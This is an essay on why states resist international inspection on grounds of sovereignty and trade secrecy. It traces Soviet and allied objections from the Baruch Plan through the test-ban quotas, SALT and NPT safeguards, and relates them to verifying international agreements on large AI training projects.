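# Sovereignty and trade secrets as objections to international inspection, from Soviet arms control to AI

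## What inspection reveals and why it is resisted

In an international inspection, foreign or international officials visit sites on a state's territory to check whether it is keeping an agreement. Governments have accepted inspections of nuclear plants, missile bases and chemical works, but they have also refused them many times, sometimes after accepting the rule the inspectors were meant to check. Two reasons recur. One is sovereignty, the view that outsiders have no right to inspect at all. The other is secrecy, the concern that inspectors will see things unrelated to what they came to check. Both reasons now matter for artificial intelligence, because researchers have begun to work out how states might check each other's compliance with rules on the largest AI systems.

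Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and on-site inspection is one way of doing it. A state can also monitor the other side remotely with its own satellites, seismic stations and other systems, known as national technical means, without entering the other side's territory. All of this is close to spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that the agencies that monitor arms control tend to dislike having their work called intelligence collection, although practitioners and scholars concede at least part of the connection.

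An inspector of AI development would be interested in data centers, training code and model weights. An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips on which firms train and run AI models. Training code is the programs and settings a developer uses to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for months at a time. They find that, whatever the rule, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can test them. Developers most want to protect these same models, data and code from theft.

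### Two objections that need different answers

The sovereignty objection is the claim that outsiders have no right to inspect or judge, whatever they would see. The secrecy objection is the claim that inspectors would learn military or commercial facts unrelated to compliance. A government can raise both at once, and usually has no reason to distinguish between them.

The secrecy and sovereignty objections need different remedies. The secrecy objection weakens as inspectors see less. The host can cover the equipment next to the missile (negotiators call such rules managed access), or the two sides can agree on an instrument that shows only a pass or a fail (an information barrier). These measures don't resolve the sovereignty objection, because an inspector who sees only a sealed box is still a foreign official with the power to demand entry and judge the host's conduct. Satellites remove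 the need for entry, but foreigners still judge the host. The sovereignty objection, if it can be answered at all, requires a change in who inspects, whether the rule binds everyone equally, or who has the last word when the host refuses.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe also distinguish sovereignty concerns from excessive secrecy, counting each as a cause of the Baruch Plan's failure. The plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body.

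### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspection reveals more than compliance. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who could agree on the outcome beforehand would both save the money. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state can always relieve that fear by letting the other side in to check that it complies.

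They build a model in which one state may arm and the other watches. A deal has to pass two tests. The first concerns detection. In their basic case the host will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where τ is the chance that the other side detects a secret arms effort that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds within one period, S is the saving that the deal leaves to share out, W is what the host could expect from conflict once newly armed, V is what it gets after punishment, k is the cost of the effort and δ discounts the future. On the left stands what the host risks by cheating, on the right what it hopes to gain. The inequality sets a floor under τ. If satellites and spies already reach that floor, the parties can sign without inspectors.

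The second test is whether inspection reveals too much. Access may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. That point is the most access a deal can allow. Where remote monitoring is not enough, a deal is possible only if the minimum access required by the first test does not exceed this limit. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm.

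If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no head start, so the other state would be no worse off than without a treaty, and both would save the cost of the race for as long as the deal held.

Some invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the host state gains 20 by cheating, whether or not anyone notices, and loses 50 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, it expects to gain 20 − 50p from cheating, which falls to zero at p = 0.4. The rival will therefore not sign unless the chance of detection is at least 40%. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 15 to the host because it can buy fewer weapons.

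Now suppose inspectors can reach a 40% chance of detection only by walking through the whole missile plant, where they would also learn the range and weak points of missiles that the treaty permits. The host values the damage from revealing this at 25, which would leave it with 15 − 25 = −10, so it refuses even though it never meant to cheat. Offering half the access does not help, because if the chance of detection drops to 20%, cheating yields a net gain of 20 − 10 = 10, and the rival can work this out too.

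Change one thing. Inspectors stay outside, at the plant's only gate, and check each missile that leaves with an instrument that recognises the banned type. Detection is again 40%, but the damage falls to 5. The host is ahead by 10 and signs. (The example treats exposure as a plain cost to the host. In Coe and Vaynman's model the danger is that the other side will act on what it learns, but the squeeze is the same.)

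The sovereignty objection fits this arithmetic badly. Suppose the host counts the presence of any foreign inspector on its soil as a loss of 18, whatever the inspector sees. Even the gate arrangement then leaves it at 15 − 5 − 18 = −8, and cutting exposure to zero only improves that to −3. Coe and Vaynman's result that a harmless inspection always permits a deal assumes that this loss is zero. They acknowledge in a footnote that a large enough inspection budget could block a treaty by itself, and a sovereignty loss would work in the same way. Their theory explains the secrecy objection well, but it hardly addresses a government's objection to the visit itself.

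Their evidence from between the world wars fits it well. The great powers limited battleships at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930 without inspection, because a battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about one. But a factory for commercial planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast, so France wanted inspectors for these. Britain refused, and its internal papers show why. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspection would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France was among those Britain most wanted to hide this from, because it relied on a British guarantee against Germany and would have seen how little the guarantee was worth.

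### Where forbidden and permitted work look alike

Checking compliance without exposing other secrets is harder for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, obstructs arms control. Nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label explains little, and the paper instead distinguishes two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When this is hard, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, each inspection reveals more about activities other than the one being inspected. An inspector checking that a drone factory builds no armed drones may also learn how the country would produce other military drones in wartime, and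 how its firms make the power systems in their commercial drones.

The drawbacks of inspection are greatest when both difficulties are present, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. One case from each of their four combinations illustrates this.

| | Military and civilian use easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of methods | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection |
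| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements that states check by their own intelligence | Space technology since 1970: talks, no agreement |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only close inspection can verify how it is being used. But reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so an inspector inside one learns little about the country's army or air force.

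By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. By the 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on space, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections that might verify such a ban could reveal enough information to pose "an unacceptable risk".

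Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 technologies into 29 historical episodes. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol. Vaynman and Volpe graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and no episode contradicted their theory, which is a reason for some caution about the result. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one is hidden in its code, and because AI will be built into so many other products and forces. AI is not among the 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation. It also depends on inspectors having to see the algorithms. Baker and colleagues look for ways to check declared code and models without exposing them, though many of the devices needed do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

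### Honest refusal and pretext

A state with something to hide will also talk about its sovereignty and its secrets. From outside, the locked door looks the same.

Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War most closely. United Nations inspectors were there to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while the United States was trying to get him overthrown. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programs also guarded him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, while some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime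 might also explain it. Iraq had no such weapons by then. It had suspended its programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons program, which came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq obstructed inspectors at first to hide violations and later mainly to keep Saddam alive, but the inspectors met much the same conduct in both periods. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain why the Americans misread the later obstruction.

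Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as presumptive evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a breach in its own right. Iraq is a warning against presuming a violation. Treating refusal as a breach is safer because it penalises the refusal without assuming that the state is hiding something. Treaty drafters can also offer narrower access that lets inspectors answer the same question. In the invented example, the honest host who refused the plant tour would accept checks at the gate, while a cheat would want neither. This offer helps distinguish honest states from cheats in some cases, but it fails with a state that objects to foreign inspectors as such, since that state will refuse the gate checks too and look guilty.

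Coe and Vaynman argue that a neutral inspectorate that reported only on compliance would in principle remove the trade-off. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the adversary had no agents in it. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but Iraq had good reason to suspect that an adversary had agents among them.

### Whether the terms of inspection matter at all

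Some analysts doubt that inspection is the real obstacle to agreement. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that someone who reads only the official records of Soviet–American talks could easily conclude that compliance was the main barrier, which would be "highly misleading". Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be seriously open to a verifiable agreement before anyone can design one, and he sees little sign of that today. In his view, leaders do not feel the harm of having no agreement, and each side worries that looking eager will oblige it to make concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, raises a similar doubt about AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability,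 which may be missing from an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is so difficult largely because the trade-off is severe. Each side refuses inspection intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks, who then block the treaty. They add that even people who want superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. The second argument is weaker, since a government that expects to win a race outright may see little to gain from calling it off.

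Better support comes from the talks that Vaynman and Volpe describe. In June 1979 Washington and Moscow signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles that each could watch from above. In the same months, their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck on how to tell a weapon from a shuttle. The two governments and the state of their relations were the same in both negotiations, so a general lack of political will cannot explain the difference. This comparison does not refute Weisiger, because both models assume that the parties would gain from a deal. A government that sees no gain will not sign, however discreet the inspection.

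## Soviet refusal and the test-ban quotas, 1946–1980

The Soviet Union refused foreign inspection for most of the Cold War, citing both sovereignty and secrecy. The dispute began on 14 June 1946 with the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would hand over its know-how, its plants and finally its few bombs, but only in stages, as the authority took control elsewhere. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment.

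The consultants behind the original American scheme had preferred international ownership of nuclear plants partly because they disliked inspection. If governments ran their own plants, large numbers of inspectors would have to come in and guess what each plant was for, and the consultants expected them to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". If only the international authority could lawfully run a uranium mine or a plutonium reactor, any national one would be a violation, whatever its purpose. States would then face fewer inspectors, but they would lose control of whole industries.

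### Gromyko's objection and the offer of June 1947

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied in July 1946 that the proposed inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty. "No inspection as such can guarantee peace and security," he said, arguing that only cooperation among the members of the United Nations could provide real control. In 1947 he told the Security Council that international ownership and management were "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He expected the control body to meddle in the internal life of states and eventually make arbitrary decisions on matters within their domestic jurisdiction.

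This objection rests almost entirely on sovereignty. Baruch answered that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that the freedom to sign one is part of being sovereign. His answer addresses the objection to being bound by a rule, but it is less relevant to a government that expects to be outvoted whenever the rule is applied. On the commission of twelve, the Soviet Union could count only on Poland.

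Gromyko's first counter-proposal, five days after Baruch's speech, included no international inspection. States would ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. They would also pass laws within six months to punish violations, so each government would police itself.

Soviet officials saw that this position was weak. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary by the historian David Holloway on Stalin's cables, describes what followed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Foreign Minister Molotov asked Stalin to approve permanent international control with "special inspection bodies". Stalin agreed within two days. His only comment was that the temporary inspection of general arms reductions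 should stay separate from permanent atomic inspection.

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a detailed plan for an International Control Commission, whose own multinational inspectors would periodically visit uranium mines and the plants that produced atomic materials and energy. Inspectors could check the accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and study production as far as control required. They could also carry out special investigations where they suspected a violation. Gromyko ruled out continuous inspection because that would turn into supervision and management.

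Bertrand Goldschmidt's *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) compares the Soviet plan with the safeguards that most countries later accepted under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Goldschmidt advised the French delegation in 1947 and helped write the statement rejecting the plan. The day after Gromyko's speech, he wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. In his words, the Russians were telling the Americans, "raise your nuclear secrecy curtain and we will raise our iron one", at least far enough for visits to mines and plants.

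The majority on the Commission rejected the plan by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948, after only a few meetings on it. Its experts objected that periodic visits could not prevent a state from diverting material or detect a hidden plant, and that the plan had no prompt means of enforcement. They also objected that Moscow wanted the ban on atomic weapons in force before the parties concluded the inspection treaty. This order would have let Moscow see the United States disarm before giving up the secrecy around its own uranium mines and nuclear centres. Washington wanted control established before it gave up its bombs. By January 1952 the Soviet side was proposing that the ban and control begin at the same time, though still with limits on interference by the control body.

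It is unclear whether Stalin meant the offer of 1947. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway stresses that presenting a coherent alternative made political sense even if Stalin expected no agreement. Goldschmidt also allows that the Politburo may have felt safe offering inspections because it was sure the West would refuse them. The Americans did little to find out. Within days of the offer, Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, told the State Department official Joseph Johnson that he thought he could defeat the Soviet effort to send the plan to the working committee. In a telegram to Washington, Osborn instead considered sending the Security Council two rival plans for comparison.

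The offer shows that Moscow could formally endorse foreign inspection without treating the idea itself as a violation of sovereignty, though it doesn't establish that Soviet and foreign inspectors would ever have entered a Soviet plant together. Moscow would not accept foreign ownership, a permanent foreign presence in its plants, or punishment that it could not veto.

### Fixed posts and open skies

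On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government presented a new disarmament plan. *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), the pamphlet it published with the text, put "strict international control and inspection" in its subtitle. The plan would station foreign observers at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. An army preparing to invade must move troops and equipment through such places, so observers there could notice the build-up without travelling through the rest of the country.

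Western governments saw this as an advance but distrusted the conditions. The plan did not clearly put the observers in place before disarmament began, and it did not let them go wherever they wished. It was also part of a package that would have closed military bases on foreign soil, a major concession for the United States, whose forces in Europe depended on them.

President Eisenhower answered with his Open Skies proposal at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. The two countries would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. American aircraft would have covered the Soviet Union, rather than the few chosen points on the ground that the Soviet posts would have covered.

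Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security and would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. According to the History Channel's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, he also called the plan an "espionage plot".

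He had a point, since equal rights of overflight would have taught the Americans more than the Soviets. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, observes that Moscow could learn much of what it needed from the American press, public debate and congressional hearings. Washington had no comparable source. The Americans also gained from the Soviet refusal. Baker, Hart and Doherty, in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, call the disarmament talks of those years largely propaganda exercises and count Open Skies as an American propaganda success.

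### What Soviet secrecy protected

Historians often attribute the refusals to Soviet weakness. Adam Ulam argued in 1971 that the regime regarded Western ignorance of the country's real condition as one of its greatest assets. By 1947 most people in the West already knew that the Soviet Union was a police state, but they knew less about the scale of its wartime destruction and demobilisation. A more accurate picture might have tempted Washington to exploit that weakness. The British Admiralty had similar worries about exposing its own shortages between the wars.

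In Goldschmidt's narrower account, Moscow relied on hiding the location of its bases and factories as protection against American atomic bombing. Unlike Ulam's explanation, this one applies equally to strong and weak countries, since both have as much reason to keep a rival from drawing up a list of targets.

The documents support these explanations unevenly. The cables of 1946, as Holloway describes them, deal with the wording of resolutions and the Soviet position at the United Nations, and do not establish why Stalin wanted secrecy. The buffet conversation is better evidence because Khrushchev spoke plainly about intelligence, but his words are consistent with either fear for his airfields or fear of being exposed as weak. He was more direct in the memoirs he dictated after his fall, where he recalled that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak, and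 that this might have encouraged an attack. This strongly supports Ulam, though it comes from a retired politician explaining his own decisions.

American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 Washington knew that the Soviet force of long-range missiles was small and said publicly that its own forces were far stronger. After that, Moscow had less reason to refuse inspection to hide its weakness, and less still once it reached rough nuclear parity around 1970. It became more relaxed about satellites but still refused nearly all inspection on its soil. This suggests that hiding weakness explains the refusals of the 1940s and 1950s much better than those of the 1970s, when other secrets and the sovereignty objection must explain more.

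### Control posts and unexplained earthquakes

A ban on nuclear tests needed less access than a ban on nuclear weapons, because an explosion sends out signals that instruments can detect from far away. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. They proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts around the world and about ten ships. Each post would need about 30 people, or roughly 5,000 across all the land posts. The staff would also inspect the sites of suspected explosions.

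A second conference that year, on surprise attack, produced no agreement. The West sent technical experts and the Soviet Union sent political representatives, who again proposed ground posts. Baker, Hart and Doherty report that Western governments saw the Soviet version as little better than self-inspection.

The test-ban experts had agreed on much more, but they could not reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so every seismograph should record a push first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, and some stations record a push first while others record a pull. A clear pull therefore identifies an earthquake. When the event is small, however, background noise can hide the first movement at distant stations, and the few stations that do record it may all be in places where it is a push.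 Seismologists can then locate the event roughly, but they cannot rule out a bomb.

The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would remain indistinguishable from underground explosions of about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests in Nevada that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, which made the problem look worse. Physicists then calculated that a state could muffle a test by firing it in a large underground cavity. Only a visit could settle a doubtful case, because inspectors could search the area for signs of digging and drill for radioactive rock.

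Washington therefore saw on-site inspection as necessary to explain whatever the seismographs could not. That purpose made inspection suspicious to Moscow, because the inspectors' destination would depend on where an ambiguous tremor occurred and on the other side's choice. One attraction of the 1955 ground posts for the Soviets was that everyone would know in advance where the foreigners were.

### From twenty inspections to seven

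The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a compromise during a visit to Moscow in early 1959: each side would have a fixed number of inspections a year. The quota would limit the exposure of the inspected country, and the other side could use its inspections without first proving its suspicions. Khrushchev took up the idea, and the negotiators turned to how many inspections to allow.

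By 1960 the Americans were asking for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and that July the Soviets offered three. In 1961 the Western powers moved to a range of 12 to 20, depending on the number of suspicious events. Relations had worsened by then, and Moscow wanted the control organisation to be run by a three-member directorate, with one member from each bloc and one neutral. Since all three would have had to agree, this amounted to a Soviet veto over inspections.

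On 28 November 1961 the Soviet Union went further and proposed a test ban that relied entirely on each country's own monitoring, with no international inspectors. According to a United Nations report, negotiators at the 1962 disarmament conference began with this proposal and a rival British–American draft treaty. On 16 April eight non-aligned delegations, including India, Mexico and Sweden, proposed a compromise. A commission of scientists would examine suspicious events, and a suspected state could invite it to visit. The proposal did not make clear whether the state had to issue the invitation, so each side interpreted the wording as supporting its own position.

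After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev returned to the quota. He wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections a year in earthquake regions, and proposed three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Foreigners could help deliver the sealed instruments to these stations, provided the Soviet side could take precautions against spying on the way. These terms addressed the secrecy objection by limiting what visitors saw.

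Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told his Soviet counterpart that a few inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. Washington asked for eight to ten, then lowered its request to seven in February 1963. The Soviet side stayed at three and withdrew that offer in the spring. Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections only for the Americans to ask for a higher number. He would not ask his colleagues to accept more.

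The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. Before settling the number of inspections, the Americans wanted to decide how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the team and which events would qualify, while the Soviets wanted to settle the number first. Three wide searches might have been more useful than seven narrow ones, but might also have exposed more of the host's secrets.

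### What a quota could catch

If seismographs leave N events unexplained in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors visit q of these events at random, the probability that they visit the test is q/N. With 100 unexplained events, 20 inspections give a 20% chance, seven give 7% and three give 3%.

A single test may be worth little, however, and a state developing a weapon might want several. If five of the 100 events are tests, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is

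1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98) ≈ 14%

for three inspections, because each factor is the chance that the next visit also goes to a real earthquake. The same calculation for the other quotas gives these results:

| Inspections a year | One secret test among 100 events | At least one of five secret tests among 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

On these figures, neither seven nor three inspections offers much protection against a single test. But the chance of catching a test depends as much on the number of unexplained events as on the number of inspections. If better seismographs cut the 100 events to 35, seven inspections give the same 20% chance of catching the test that 20 inspections gave before. In 1962 American scientists concluded that they had overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes that might be mistaken for tests, which helps explain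 how the Americans could demand fewer inspections without accepting greater risk.

Inspectors would also use clues to choose which events to visit. They would leave out tremors far below the seabed and go first to events near a mine, a new road or a known test site. If such clues narrowed 100 events to ten, with the test among them, three visits would have a 30% chance of reaching it and seven visits a 70% chance. The four visits in dispute would then have mattered a great deal. But inspectors might reach the right area and find no proof. If they found it only half the time, every percentage for a single test would fall by half.

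The importance of the gap between seven inspections and three therefore depended on how good the seismology and the intelligence were, but the quota debate tended to obscure this. Numbers were also easier to defend at home than probabilities. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents already considered seven too few, and Khrushchev had colleagues who saw each additional visit as another opportunity for spies. The trade-off between detection and exposure was real, but by 1963 both leaders were also bargaining over prestige.

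### A ban on tests that outsiders could detect

In the summer of 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. The treaty provides for no inspectors or control posts.

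The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't need on-site inspections, because the tests it banned could be detected from a distance. Wind carries the debris of an atmospheric test across borders, where other countries can collect it, and the pressure wave also travels far enough to detect. Sound from an underwater explosion crosses oceans, and satellites could watch for tests in space. Remote monitoring alone met Coe and Vaynman's minimum for detection.

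Underground tests remained legal, so both superpowers moved their programs underground and went on developing warheads there for decades. The gap of four inspections between the two sides was only part of the reason. Weapons designers and military officers in both countries wanted to keep testing, and a compromise quota of, say, five inspections would still have had to overcome their opposition.

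### Satellites in place of inspectors

Satellites made the same solution possible for the weapons themselves. Baker, Hart and Doherty describe how American policy moved in the 1960s from plans for general disarmament, which had assumed inspectors everywhere, to narrower agreements on things that could be seen from space. On-site inspection became much less important.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One limited defences against ballistic missiles and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both relied on national technical means of verification. They prohibited each party from interfering with the other's technical means, for instance by blinding a satellite, and from using deliberate concealment to impede verification.

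This was a large concession for a government that had called aerial photography espionage. Moscow accepted a legal duty not to interfere with foreign reconnaissance, at least where it served to check the agreements. But no foreign inspectors entered the country, and no international body judged compliance. The two governments took their complaints to a joint commission, where neither could overrule the other. The concealment rule also didn't require either side to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

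SALT counted launchers rather than warheads because, as Dewey points out, nobody could verify the number of warheads without the on-site inspection that Moscow refused. Satellites could see missile silos, which are large and take a long time to dig, but they couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. In 1987, Dewey says, American analysts still weren't sure whether the largest Soviet missile carried ten, fourteen or more. Both countries therefore added warheads while staying within the launcher limits.

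The SALT II agreement of 1979 made it possible to count some of this by rule. If a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever was inside. This rule sacrificed some accuracy but removed the need to look inside each missile. The agreement also allowed visible differences in design to mark which bombers carried cruise missiles, so that each side could tell them apart by satellite.

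Dewey doubts that the ban on concealment worked. He cites a 1986 CIA memorandum according to which Soviet concealment had become more extensive since SALT I. He was arguing for a much stricter treaty and chose his evidence accordingly, but the weakness he describes is real, because satellites can only find what they are pointed at. By his account, a large Soviet radar that violated the missile-defence treaty went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. Inspectors restricted to declared sites would have missed it too.

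### Exceptions before Gorbachev

Even in these decades, the Soviet Union signed treaties that provided for foreign inspectors or observers. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gives observers from its main parties free access to every station and installation on the continent. American teams used this right repeatedly and visited four Soviet stations in early 1983. But Antarctica was an easy case because the treaty bans military activity there and leaves territorial claims unsettled, so a visit exposed few secrets and crossed no Soviet border.

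The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 allowed foreign observers on Soviet territory under certain conditions. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives for civil engineering, for example to stimulate gas fields and create underground storage. An agreement of 1974 had limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but without a matching rule for civil explosions, a state could have called a larger weapon test an engineering project. The 1976 treaty set the same limit for a single civil explosion but allowed groups of explosions with a higher total. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side had the right to send observers with instruments to measure the individual yields.

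This was a considerable but carefully limited step for Moscow. The host chose the place and announced the date of the explosion. Observers could measure it but had no right to search for hidden ones. No observer ever used the provision. The treaty came into force only in 1990, two years after the last Soviet civil explosion.

From 1977 to 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated again over a ban on all tests, this time without a quota. A party that suspected a test could present its evidence and request an inspection, and the other party could refuse if it gave its reasons. This right of refusal answers the sovereignty objection almost completely, since the inspected state makes the final decision. But it also lets a state that has tested secretly refuse every inspection, so q in the arithmetic above could fall to zero exactly when an inspection mattered. Supporters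 could reply that an unexplained refusal after a suspicious tremor would be politically damaging, and that three guaranteed inspections among 100 events had not offered much certainty either.

The Soviet Union also accepted ten seismic stations on its territory, with sealed equipment that would reveal tampering. It then asked for ten on British territory, although Britain has few earthquakes that could be mistaken for a nuclear test, and Britain offered one. The Soviet side treated the stations as a burden to be shared equally regardless of geology, a position easier to explain by concern for sovereignty than by the needs of detection. The negotiators were still arguing over the stations and the procedures for visits when the talks broke off in November 1980, and the Reagan administration chose not to resume them.

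## Trade secrets and civil nuclear inspection, 1967–2005

In 1967, America's allies objected to inspection on commercial grounds. The United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would open their civil nuclear industries to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models a proposed AI agency on the IAEA. States that already had nuclear weapons could keep them and would not have to admit inspectors under the treaty.

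### The espionage dispute

West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, but it hoped to build a large commercial nuclear industry. Its firms wanted to export reactors, and its laboratories were working on fast breeder reactors and on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. Politicians and industrialists feared that inspectors would learn over repeat visits how a process worked, where it failed and what it cost. Some inspectors would be Americans, whose firms led the world reactor market, and others might come from the Soviet bloc. Japan, which was also building a nuclear industry, had the same worry.

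The exemption for nuclear-weapon states made the grievance worse. German and Japanese firms would have to admit foreign inspectors to their plants, while their American competitors would not. The exemption also raised a sovereignty objection, because the United States was asking West Germany and Japan to accept a permanently lower rank.

The Euratom states also had an inspectorate of their own to protect. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had been checking civil plants in its six member countries for years. Moscow regarded this as allies inspecting each other, but the members did not want IAEA inspectors to displace Euratom's. According to the preamble of the later agreement, reproduced on the contracts site Law Insider, the members that signed the treaty required safeguards to be set out in a verification agreement that left the rights and obligations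 of the states and the Community unaffected. They concluded that agreement in 1973. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA verified their findings. Japan then held out for terms as good as Euratom's and ratified the treaty only in 1976.

The United States and Britain tried to remove the complaint about unequal treatment. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those of direct significance to national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers made German trade secrets no safer, but they meant that American and British firms would run the same risk. This equality was partly symbolic, because the American agreement took effect only in 1980 and the IAEA could afford to inspect just a few of the listed plants. Negotiators wrote a completely new text for Britain, though the European Commission (1979)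 expected it to produce safeguards similar to those in the rest of the Community.

The fear of spies may not have been entirely sincere. Some conservatives in Bonn disliked the treaty because it closed off any German share in nuclear weapons, and trade secrets made a more respectable argument abroad. The IAEA's older safeguards rules also already required it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". But a promise of silence does not help much if an inspector has seen the process and later goes to work for a competitor. German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre took the problem seriously enough to propose measuring nuclear material with instruments at a few fixed places and keeping people out of the rest of the plant. The treaty's preamble endorsed the idea, and West Germany ratified in 1975.

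### What the model agreement conceded

A committee of IAEA member states turned these demands into a model agreement in 1970 and 1971. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, sets out its terms. Its safeguards rely on bookkeeping. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 100 and ships 98. The books should show 12 tonnes. If inspectors find 11.9, 100 kilograms are unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. They can do this by weighing and sampling the uranium coming in, going out and in storage, without learning how the factory makes its fuel.

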